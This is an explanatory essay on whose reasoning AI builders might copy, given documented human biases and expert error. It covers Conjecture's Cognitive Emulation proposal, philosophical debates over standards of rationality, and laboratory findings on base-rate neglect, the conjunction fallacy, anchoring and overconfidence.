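# Which human reasoning is worth emulating, given cognitive bias and expert error

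## What it means to emulate human reasoning

Emulating human reasoning means building a system that reproduces how a person reasons, or at least the judgments that person would give. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have proposed doing this deliberately, because people know a lot about how other people think and very little about what happens inside a large neural network. It also happens without anyone intending it, because language models learn largely from human writing.

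Psychologists have documented reasoning mistakes that most people make in the same direction, and in many fields experts predict worse than a simple formula that uses the same information. A system that faithfully copies human reasoning will probably make the same mistakes, and it can make them in far more places than a person could. So it matters whose reasoning a builder copies, which part of the person they copy, and for which tasks.

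### Answers, steps and brains

An experienced emergency physician judges whether patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. An engineer could copy her answers, the steps of her reasoning, or her whole brain.

To copy a medical expert's answers, an engineer collects several thousand of her old cases and trains a system to predict her verdicts from the case notes. This doesn't require knowing how she thinks. The system may reach her verdicts in a way she never would, perhaps by relying on a quirk in how the hospital writes its notes, so its agreement with her on old cases is weak evidence that it would agree with her on new kinds of cases.

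Copying the steps is more work. The engineer has to find out what the doctor looks at first, what makes her change her mind, and when she stops thinking and orders a test. Someone can then read and check each step. If she ignores how rare heart attacks are in patients under thirty, the copy will have the same omission, but a reader may spot it and fix it.

A copy of the physician's whole brain would simulate her neurons. The economist Robin Hanson popularised the name "ems" for such simulations. Trust in the simulation would rest entirely on the copying process, so nobody would have to understand its answers or the steps behind them. The simulated physician would presumably also get tired late in a night shift and sometimes disagree with her conclusions from the day before.

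### The Cognitive Emulation proposal

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, built a research programme around copying the steps of human reasoning. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the aim as building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A modern chess program beats every human player by examining far more positions than anyone could hold in mind. Conjecture's system would presumably recognise familiar patterns, weigh a handful of moves and look a short way ahead, and it would lose to the ordinary program. The company accepted this weaker performance. It wanted AI that stays within roughly human ability, because the builders of current models cannot predict what the next one will be able to do. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after OpenAI released it.

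Conjecture called this "logical" emulation to distinguish it from simulating neurons. A step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, so long as the outputs matched a human mind's and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Where the builders could not avoid an opaque component, they were to mark it clearly, much as the programming language Rust requires programmers to label code where its usual memory guarantees do not hold.

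The company called opaque computation "Magic" and admitted that this includes a lot of human intuition, which limits the plan. Suppose the physician's most valuable skill is sensing that a patient looks wrong, and she cannot explain how she does it. Nobody can write down that step of her reasoning. The builder can leave it out and lose the skill, or train a network on her verdicts for that step alone, which is still copying answers, though on a smaller scale.

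None of this requires people to reason well, and Conjecture did not claim that they do. Its systems would be as safe as humans, for the same reasons that humans are or are not safe, and would tend to fail in the ways people do. The argument for accepting human faults is that they are familiar. People have long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably or at least does limited damage, and Conjecture did not expect it to hold up unusually well far outside them. Lawmakers and regulators also assume that whoever they govern has human abilities. A bank, for example, requires two people to approve a large payment because one clerk might be tired or dishonest. Conjecture proposed testing emulations by substituting them for the people in any scheme and seeing whether it still behaves in much the same way.

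This is a fairly convincing reason to prefer known faults to unknown ones. A planner who knows that people underestimate how long projects take can add a margin, but can't do the same for a failure nobody has imagined. It is a weaker reason to think that existing institutions would carry over. Conjecture notes that laws rely on people's emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits as well as limits on their ability, but in the next part of the proposal it expects that builders can mostly factor emotions, values and desires out of the system. Fear of prison is part of why laws work on people, so an emulation that reasons like an accountant and has nothing to lose might well fail the company's own swapping test where it matters most.

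Outsiders had trouble judging the plan. Conjecture withheld most of the technical detail because it thought most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. One commenter on the copy of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, complained that it gave too little detail to evaluate and omitted most of the points its viability depends on. A separate forum post, *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, raised the possibility that the company meant to use cognitive architectures, designs that join separate modules for things like memory and planning, and the question of why the result should then be human-like. Someone replied that a post with answers would follow in a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether it was still coming.

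Conjecture then turned the programme into a product. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (Conjecture, 2023) describes libraries of small, readable procedures that use language models sparingly, with a person in the loop who can edit a procedure when it goes wrong. The company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, committed fully to the idea the following winter. His *2 Years* (2024) describes hybrids of language models and ordinary software that break a task into elementary steps, perform each step with perfect accuracy, and repeat the task any number of times without error. Conjecture was already working on this with its first business customers. Humans are not perfectly accurate, and it is hard to say how much of the chess idea survived in these systems.

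By the end of that year, Leahy and Alfour (2024) had moved the emulation of human thought to the last of five phases in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, after cloud infrastructure, a new programming language and two stages of scaling up, though they said they had already done a fair amount of work on it. They repeated the argument that institutions are already adapted to human-type thinking. One milestone was to capture the proof techniques that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth, in a form that software could reuse. They deferred their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

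None of the company's four accounts describes an experiment that compared a system's judgments with those of the people it emulated. The case for copying the steps of human reasoning therefore rests on argument, and evidence about which features of that reasoning a copy preserves has to come from other sources.

### Learning from outcomes instead

The main alternative to emulation is to train a system on outcomes. To emulate the physician, the builder trains the system to match her diagnosis of each patient, whereas a system that learns from outcomes is trained to match what later tests showed the patient had. Both systems can be given the same case notes, and their training targets differ only in the cases she got wrong.

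Let x be the information about a case, J the person's judgment and T the truth. With enough data and flexibility, a system trained to minimise squared error against the judgments learns to predict the average J for cases that look like x. If it is trained against the outcomes instead, it learns to predict the average T for those cases. More data on the person's judgments therefore brings an emulator closer to her, but once it matches her, adding more doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

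Chess shows how much human guidance a system can do without. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules and from the results of games against itself, with no human games to imitate. It became far stronger than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 after years of hand work by its engineers. Conjecture cites the same pair, as an analogy for why its own path to general AI would be the slower one. (Deep Blue did not think like a person either, so the comparison bears on human input generally more than on emulation.)

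This method suits chess because every game ends in a clear result, but for many judgments the result arrives years later, or never arrives in a form that anyone can score. Nobody can look up whether a prison sentence was fair or whether a research plan was the sensible one. Decisions can also distort the record. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. A system trained only to achieve a score may also do so in a way that nobody understands, which is why Conjecture ruled out training whole systems by this method. In practice, developers combine the methods. Today's language models learn first from human text and then, in subjects like mathematics and programming, partly from whether their answers are correct.

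### Bias, noise and calibration

How a copy compares with the original depends on what kind of error the original makes. Bias is error that leans the same way on average, so averaging many judgments does not remove it. A surveyor who values houses 10% too high on average is biased. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by one person or several. An example of noise is when a surveyor values the same house at £300,000 on Monday and £340,000 on Thursday, though neither the house nor the market has changed.

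People often state probabilities instead of quantities, and these can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and the same holds for the other numbers she uses. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

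If a forecaster is overconfident, and events he gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, a system that copies him will also give those events a 90% chance. This is easy to correct by reading each 90% as 70%, but only someone who has recorded the outcomes can make that correction. So even a builder whose goal is to copy human judgments needs some data on outcomes to find the errors in them.

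For quantities, bias and noise combine by a simple rule. Take one case with a known true value and a large number of judgments of it. Subtract the true value from each judgment, square the differences so that large misses count for more than small ones, and average them. The result is the mean squared error, and

**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

where bias is the average judgment minus the true value, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around their own average. To see why, split each error into the judgment's distance from the average judgment and the average judgment's distance from the truth. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part, plus twice their product. Distances from an average always sum to zero, and the distance from the average to the truth is the same for every judgment, so the products cancel and only the two squares remain.

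Suppose the true value is 100 and a judge's estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 15. The bias is 10 and the noise is 15, so the mean squared error is 10² + 15² = 325, and noise accounts for more than two thirds of it.

Suppose a system copies the judge's average policy, giving for every case the figure the judge would give on average. It answers 110 every time. This removes the noise and leaves an error of 100, so the copy does better than the judge. Averaging a thousand such copies still leaves an error of 100, because they all answer 110. If the copies kept the judge's scatter and varied independently, averaging a thousand of them would do no better, with an error of 100 + 225/1,000, or about 100.2. A thousand different people could do better if some leaned high and others low. If they all leaned high by 10, asking more of them would not help, because averaging does not remove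 an error they share.

Leahy describes a system that repeats a task without fault. Such a system would avoid noise, meaning random variation between repetitions, but it would also repeat any bias in the procedure.

The rule applies to each case separately, which matters because a judge can be biased in opposite directions on different cases. Suppose a surveyor overvalues large houses by £10,000 and undervalues small ones by £10,000. Across equal numbers of large and small houses, her errors average to zero, so anyone who checked only that average would call her unbiased. With errors measured in thousands of pounds, her average policy still has a squared error of 100 on every house, and so does a copy of it.

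## Philosophical arguments about what counts as good reasoning

A builder who wants to copy only good reasoners has to identify them. This is fairly easy with house prices, because the eventual sale shows which surveyor was closest. It is harder when two people reason differently from the same facts and no result will soon show who is right. The builder then needs a standard of good reasoning, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several that would select different people. Rysiew describes this dispute, known as the Rationality Wars. Some researchers conclude from people's poor results on reasoning tasks that people may be quite irrational, while others conclude that the standards need revising.

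### Fitting rules to intuitions

David Hume asked why the fact that bread has nourished us so far justifies believing that it will keep doing so. The philosopher Nelson Goodman answered that people justify a rule of reasoning by checking that it gives conclusions they accept, and justify a conclusion by checking that it follows from rules they accept. When the two clash, they change one or the other. For example, someone who expects whatever has always happened before to continue may notice that this rule implies she will live forever, since she has woken up every morning so far. She rejects the conclusion and narrows the rule. Goodman admitted that the procedure is circular, but thought that agreement between rules and conclusions was all the justification either needed. John Rawls later called this agreement "reflective equilibrium".

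In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this idea to argue that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A rule of reasoning is correct if it fits people's considered intuitions about particular inferences.
2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to work from the same intuitions.
3. So the correct rules and people's underlying ability cannot come apart, and wrong answers in experiments must have some other explanation.

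Cohen borrowed the idea of an underlying ability from linguistics, where a speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the grammar. A person who gets a reasoning problem wrong may likewise have the ability but have lost concentration or misread the question, or the experimenter may have marked the answer by the wrong rule. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments were among those Cohen criticized, joked that this gives defenders of human rationality a plea for every error, from temporary insanity to a mistake by the judge.

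At least one of these excuses can be tested. If wrong answers come from momentary lapses, someone who slips on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to slip on the next. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students a range of reasoning tasks and found that scores on different tasks were correlated, at about .25 to .40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that many of the errors were more than random lapses, and a copy of the students' reasoning would probably repeat them.

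If Cohen is right, a designer should copy the considered judgments of ordinary people and leave out their slips. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, points out that people are rather good at recognising rational conclusions but much worse at producing them, which supports a version of this view. He suspects that they often start from an incomplete picture of the problem. A designer might therefore do better to copy people's verdicts on arguments they are shown than the arguments they come up with.

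### The gambler's fallacy and the appeal to experts

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already argued against the first premise. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Many gamblers bet this way, and there is little reason to think they would reject the rule if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée endorsed it in an 1874 logic textbook, writing that the chances of a die face that has not yet come up grow "until they approach very near to certainty". The rule agreed with Coppée's judgments, so by Goodman's test he was justified in using it.

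Stich and Nisbett give a medical example in which 581 of 664 treated patients recover, as do 287 of 328 untreated ones. Both rates are 87.5%, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people shown figures like these still conclude that it works because so many treated patients recovered, and they will defend this reasoning as sound. Stich and Nisbett concede that the evidence that people endorse bad rules is weaker than the evidence that they use them.

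A defender of Goodman can reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a gambler will often give up the fallacy when someone asks how earlier throws could affect later ones. But they also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin comes out about even in the long run, so extra tails have to follow a run of heads. They stopped on moral grounds before converting anyone, so they never found out how often this would succeed. They conclude that reflection has no single end point, and that where a person ends up depends partly on who guides them.

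The two arguments are not equally good, though. If ten heads in a row precede 10,000 ordinary flips, half of them heads, the total is 5,010 heads in 10,010 flips, or 50.05%. The proportion of heads gets close to half without any extra tails. Someone who kept thinking might discover this, but only with enough mathematics, and most gamblers have no mathematician to help them.

Stich and Nisbett first revised the definition so that a rule is justified if experts on inference accept it after reflection. This deals with the gambler, but a person who says "the experts reject this rule, and they are wrong" would be contradicting himself, because "justified" would simply mean that the experts accept it. Defying experts is often foolish, but it isn't self-contradictory. The paper therefore ends with a looser definition, in which calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice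 of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Disputes about who those people are would then resemble political disputes, which depend on factors such as social power and historical accident.

A designer who accepts this will copy recognised experts, and will need some other reason for choosing them. Reputation is a risky reason. Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his book first came out, so anyone looking for an authority on inference at the time could reasonably have picked him.

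The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2* lists some of the groups whose intuitions might count: ordinary people, analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians or the Yanomami of the Amazon. Stich later argued, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, that reflective equilibrium cannot be used to choose between different ways of thinking. If so, a builder can't use it to decide whom to copy, since people who reason differently may each be fully satisfied with their own rules.

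### What people accept when they understand more

In 2000, Stanovich and West offered a way to judge whether a textbook rule is the right standard. They started from a remark by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that the better people understand a sound rule, the readier they are to accept it. On most disputed problems, some people without training give the textbook answer. If those people tend to understand the problem best, that is evidence for the textbook rule, and if they don't, the experimenters may be using the wrong rule.

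Stanovich and West mostly measured ability by students' scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The results varied a good deal by task.

| Task | How the textbook answer related to ability |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a syllogism is valid when its conclusion is unbelievable, or the reverse | Correlation of .41 to .47 |
| Choosing cards to test an "if–then" rule | .39 |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | .36 to .37 |
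| Preferring survey data to one vivid story | .35 to .38 |
| Judging from a table whether two things go together | .24 |
| Not overestimating how many others share one's opinion | No relation |
| Not being overconfident about one's knowledge | Negligible |
| Combining a base rate with a medical test or a witness report | Reversed |

On some of the most disputed problems, students who gave the textbook answer had higher SAT scores. In one problem, most people rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics had argued that this answer reflects a sensible reading of an oddly worded question, but the 29 students who avoided the error scored 82 points higher, on average, than the 121 who made it. Students who chose the same medical programme whether its results were described as lives saved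 or lives lost also scored higher than those who switched.

The medical test problem showed the opposite pattern. One person in 1,000 has a disease, the test always detects it, and 5% of healthy people also test positive. Testing 1,000 people gives about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. The students who put the chance above 90% were, on average, more able than those who put it below 10%. Explaining the textbook reasoning moved few of them towards it.

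Taken strictly, this result counts against the textbook answer, but the more natural conclusion is that able people sometimes agree on a mistake. The person in the problem is chosen at random, and it is hard to see what is wrong with counting the positives. Stanovich and West noted that philosophers dispute such problems, and suspected that some students reached the right figure by accident, because those students used statistics less elsewhere. A builder who picked exemplars by their SAT scores would have copied the able students' mistake.

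The argument may also be circular. The people who write ability tests were trained in the same logic and statistics as the people who write reasoning problems, so a correlation between scores on the two may partly reflect shared schooling. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, raise the possibility that rationality tests measure little beyond the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlation is also modest, at roughly .20 to .35 for tasks of this kind, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. Even at .35, ability accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people, so copying clever people would leave many of the errors in place.

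### Coherence and accuracy

The textbook answers in these disputes come from a standard of coherence, which requires a person's beliefs to obey logic and the laws of probability. The usual argument for it involves bets. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1, whatever the weather.

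That is a good reason to avoid incoherence, but coherence only requires that beliefs fit one another, not that they be accurate. Someone who is certain every morning that it will rain in Cairo is coherent and nearly always wrong. A designer who cared only about coherence would have little need to copy anyone's reasoning, because software can apply the laws of probability directly. People would be useful mainly for supplying its starting beliefs.

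The two standards can also conflict in practice. Bishop (2000), in *In praise of epistemic irresponsibility*, argues that for a wide range of real problems, the most reliable methods anyone could actually use go against what many philosophers admire, such as coherence, having good reasons and fitting the evidence. Part of his case is that ignoring evidence can make a prediction better.

### When a biased shortcut predicts better

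Psychologists often call an answer biased when it breaks a law of logic or probability. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, keep to the statistical meaning, a consistent lean in one direction, and argue that a heuristic, a mental shortcut that uses only part of the information, can beat a more thorough method even when thinking is free. They split the error of a prediction into three parts:

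**total error = bias² + variance + noise**

Variance is how much a method's answers would change if it had learned from a different sample of cases. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes, which no method can predict, and not scatter in people's judgments.

Take a clinic manager who wants to predict how long patients will need to recover from an operation. The national average is 20 days. At her clinic the true average is 24, though she doesn't know this, and individual recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days. She could ignore her own patients and always say 20. Her bias is then 4 days, which contributes 16 to the error, and her variance is zero. Or she could use the average of the patients she has seen so far. This has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of patients. With four patients that comes to 25, so the shortcut wins. With 25 patients it is 4, and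 the shortcut loses. (Unpredictable differences between patients add 100 to the error either way.)

She could also average the two figures. With four patients, this halves the bias to 2 and quarters the variance from 25 to 6.25, so the expected squared error is 2² + 6.25 = 10.25, which is lower than for either figure alone. The example therefore shows that trusting a small sample completely is a mistake, but not that she should throw the sample away.

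Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point with temperatures. They invented a place where the true yearly pattern followed a cubic curve, then fitted curves to samples of 30 noisy readings. Although a quadratic curve cannot match a cubic pattern and a tenth-degree curve can, the quadratic predicted better because the tenth-degree curve also fitted the random variation in the readings.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main example of a human shortcut is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the cue that has most often been right, perhaps whether the city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue, and it used an average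 of 2.4 cues compared with 7.7 for regression. But in one artificial environment with unrelated cues, it did worse than a version that recalculated each cue's value in light of the cues before it, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore judge a shortcut by how well it suits its setting, a standard they call ecological rationality.

Someone waiting for a working lift is right to think that its arrival becomes more likely the longer she waits. Stich and Nisbett suggest that the gambler's fallacy may come from applying this shortcut to dice.

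Conjecture's *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), an essay from the company behind Cognitive Emulation, takes the idea much further. It describes biases as habits that each exploit some regularity in the world, and argues that enough of them together produced general intelligence, though nothing close to perfect reasoning. If that is right, removing the biases from a copy of a person's reasoning may damage what made the person capable. But the essay doesn't test any particular bias, and the fact that people are both intelligent and biased doesn't show that every bias is useful.

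A designer who followed the ecological standard would copy shortcuts along with the skill of knowing where they apply. The comparisons with regression provide little evidence about that skill, since a computer ran take-the-best and worked out the order of the cues from the data. They show that the shortcut can work, but not how often people choose the right one. The shortcut's advantage over regression also depends largely on data being scarce, so a developer with a million cases has much less reason to copy a habit that suits someone who has seen thirty.

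### Counting the cost of thought

People also take shortcuts because thinking uses up time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build this into the standard. Of all the heuristics a brain could run, the best one is whichever gives the highest value of

**expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking**

They apply this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to their first guess when they estimate a number. Suppose a person's first guess is 16 points from the truth, each adjustment halves the distance, and the effort of each adjustment counts as much as 3 points of error. With no adjustments, error and effort add up to 16. One adjustment brings the total to 8 + 3 = 11, two to 4 + 6 = 10, and three to 2 + 9 = 11. She should stop after two because no other number of adjustments gives a lower total, even though her answer is still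 biased 4 points toward the first guess.

A computer that copies her answers will also be 4 points off, even though it could adjust further with much less effort. If the effort of each adjustment is equivalent to 0.1 points of error, the computer should make seven adjustments and finish about an eighth of a point from the truth. So a designer who accepts this standard should copy the way people trade accuracy against effort, but recalculate when the machine should stop. Copying the human shortcut itself makes sense only where the machine has similar limits.

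How close people come to this ideal is uncertain. In one set of planning problems, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and decision time, although their choices matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths propose keeping the term "cognitive bias" for departures from the best use of limited resources. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they are offering a method for modeling the mind, not a new standard for judging people. The difference matters because a researcher who infers from people's answers how much effort thinking takes them can make many bad answers look optimal. To avoid this, Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring mental limits separately, which they admit is still hard.

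They also expect people to reason less well about subjects where mistakes have few practical consequences, such as astronomy and philosophy. Someone can hold muddled views on either for a lifetime without suffering any harm, so a builder who wants to copy human judgment on such questions can't assume that experience has corrected it.

### Whatever reliably works

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout judge reasoning mainly by its results. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout, 2008) holds that excellent reasoning is efficient and leads reliably, across a range of conditions, to true beliefs about things that matter. They evaluate ways of forming beliefs, whereas most philosophers in this field evaluate the beliefs themselves. If their theory conflicts with our considered judgments about good reasoning, they think we should reject the judgments rather than the theory, a view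 sharply opposed to Cohen's.

Adler (2005) describes a case that is awkward for any view that judges reasoning by its reliability. Jones inspects widgets with an excellent method, while Smith plays video games and ignores the widgets, yet Smith is right more often. For example, if 99 widgets in 100 are sound and Smith passes all of them, he is right 99% of the time, while a careful inspector who makes a few mistakes might be right 97% of the time. Smith's manager is not impressed, and most people would agree with the manager.

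Bishop and Trout could reply that the important truths in a widget factory are mostly about the faulty widgets, which Smith never finds. His method is also unreliable when conditions change. If a machine breaks and half the widgets come out cracked, he will keep passing them. A copy of Smith would have an excellent record until that day, so a builder who goes by results needs to know what kinds of mistakes a person makes and whether the person's record covers unusual conditions.

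This is probably the most useful of these standards for a builder, because it allows a direct comparison between candidates. If a simple formula predicts better than an expert and takes less effort, then by this standard the builder should use the formula. But someone still has to decide which truths matter and how much effort they are worth, and a record of accuracy can't settle that. Buckareff (2009), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, objects more generally that Bishop and Trout's theory is incomplete and leaves many of the central questions about knowledge unanswered. And where nobody can score the outcomes, as with the fairness of a prison sentence, the builder again has to ask whose considered judgment to trust.

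## Laboratory experiments on human judgment

Psychologists can detect mistakes in reasoning without waiting for an outcome. One way is to set a problem whose answer follows from logic or the laws of probability, and count how many people get it right. Another is to write two versions of a problem that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of the questions, and give them to two randomly chosen groups. This second method works even when nobody knows the right answer. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant detail has affected them, and at least one group's average is wrong.

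Researchers often report the size of such a shift as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If judges' sentences for the same crime have a standard deviation of three months, a d of 0.8 means the irrelevant detail moved the average sentence by about 2.4 months.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky began much of this work around 1970. Later researchers have repeated many of their experiments with far larger samples, and some results have held up better than others.

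### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant group before the details of the case are known. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to read short descriptions of men drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and to say how likely each man was to be an engineer. Half the participants believed the group contained 70 engineers, and their answers averaged 55%. The other half believed it contained 30, and their answers averaged 50%. Someone who says 50% when there are 30 engineers should say about 84% when there are 70, so participants used the base rate, but barely. "Base-rate neglect" is still a little strong as a general label. Jonathan Koehler reviewed the research in 1996 and concluded that people nearly always give base rates some weight, and that how much depends heavily on the task.

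The effect matters most in diagnosis. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a problem about breast cancer screening. Of the women screened at age forty, 1% have cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' theorem divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

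**(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%**

In an earlier study, 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%. They seem to have estimated instead how likely a woman with cancer is to test positive.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage then restated the problem as counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, the same 7.8%. Students reasoned correctly on about 16% of such problems when they saw percentages and 46% when they saw counts, rising to 50% with the simplest wording. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% of physicians got close to the right answer on the mammogram problem with probabilities, and 46% with counts.

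Later tests also found that people did better with counts than with probabilities, but accuracy was lower than in the earlier tests. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled two decades of these experiments and found that about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with counts. This is a large improvement, but most answers were still wrong.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think human minds evolved to learn from cases as they come along, which makes percentages the wrong input. But they also point out that counts require less arithmetic. The numbers 8 and 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so a person can ignore the base rate and still be right. Under either explanation, a builder can use the result by rewriting problems as counts before collecting the judgments to copy.

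The counts have to come from the right population. Suppose a doctor trains at a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 will have cancer and test positive, and 48 will test positive without having it, so she correctly learns that a positive result means an 89% chance of cancer. If she moves to a screening programme, where cancer is much rarer, and still assumes 89%, she will badly frighten many healthy women, and so will anything that imitates her reasoning.

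### The conjunction fallacy

In the feminist bank teller problem from the disputes over norms, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% wrongly chose the second.

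Even if the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, that probably doesn't fully explain their answers. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* recounts how Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation. They split 86 people into two groups so that each person saw only one of the two descriptions, in a list to rank from most to least probable. "Feminist bank teller" got an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where a lower number means more probable. The list with the plain description also included "active in the feminist movement", but as a separate item. Without the combined description beside it, "bank teller" was less likely to suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

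The Linda result has held up in a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their analysis before they collect the data. The same replication found no conjunction effect for a companion character called James. The fallacy is real but depends on the story, so we can't treat 85% as the rate at which people make this mistake in general.

Incentives and discussion also affect the error rate. Charness, Karni and Levin reran the problem in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* and found that a small payment for the right answer cut errors well below the original level. Errors also fell sharply when participants could discuss the problem with others, with the largest drop when groups grew from two people to three.

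Discussing the Linda problem has a very different effect from voting on it. If 60% of people get it wrong, a majority vote among three people who haven't discussed it is wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. In a conversation, one person who sees the right answer can explain it to the others, who will probably recognise that it is right, as Dawes would expect. A builder would therefore get a better answer by having three people discuss the problem than by polling a thousand.

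### Anchoring

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% for those whose wheel stopped at 65.

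Anchoring has replicated better than almost any other effect in the field. Many Labs, a 2014 project that reran 13 psychological findings on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, found larger anchoring effects than the original experiments had. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and gives an average of 0.825 on a measure nearly identical to d, which remains large after corrections for unpublished failures. But the results vary enormously between experiments, and almost none of that variation is due to chance. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number, such as one from the famous wheel, when people just happen to see the anchor, and when they are paid for accuracy.

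Some of the more striking extensions of anchoring have failed to replicate or have shown weaker effects in later studies. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records two large attempts to influence people with numbers flashed too briefly to notice, neither of which found any effect. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) analysed 53 studies of how much people will pay for something, or accept to part with it. They found that early experiments gave strong, consistent results and later ones gave weaker, less consistent ones.

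### Overconfidence

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students at Harvard to estimate quantities such as the number of foreign cars imported into the United States. For each, the students gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but roughly 40% did. Feedback on their results reduced this to about 20%, still ten times the expected share.

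How overconfident people appear depends partly on how the questions are chosen. Experimenters tend to choose misleading questions, such as asking which of two cities is larger when the more famous one is smaller. In 2000, Peter Juslin and colleagues compared experiments that used hand-picked questions with experiments that drew them at random from a natural set, such as all large cities in a country. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by around nine percentage points with hand-picked questions and by close to zero with random ones. This finding seriously qualifies the claim that people are overconfident about everything.

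The choice of questions doesn't explain the business students' results, though, because people who have to produce a range themselves tend to make it too narrow even when the questions are chosen at random. They do much better when someone else supplies the range and they only have to judge how likely it is to contain the answer. A builder can therefore get well or badly calibrated judgments from the same person, depending on which of the two questions the builder asks.

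### Whether expertise protects

Most of these participants were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of the problems. A builder would normally copy an expert, so it matters whether experts make the same errors in their own field.

In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association. They asked respondents to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant). Respondents then estimated the probability that a second experiment, on 10 new subjects, would be significant on its own, using a slightly lower threshold of 1.645. The median estimate was 85%.

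A reasonable estimate of the second experiment's chance of success is just under half. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, halving the sample divides the expected z by the square root of two, which gives 2.23 / 1.41 ≈ 1.58. That is a little below the threshold, so the chance of success is about 47%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%. All of them knew, or had once known, how to do this calculation, but they evidently used their intuition instead.

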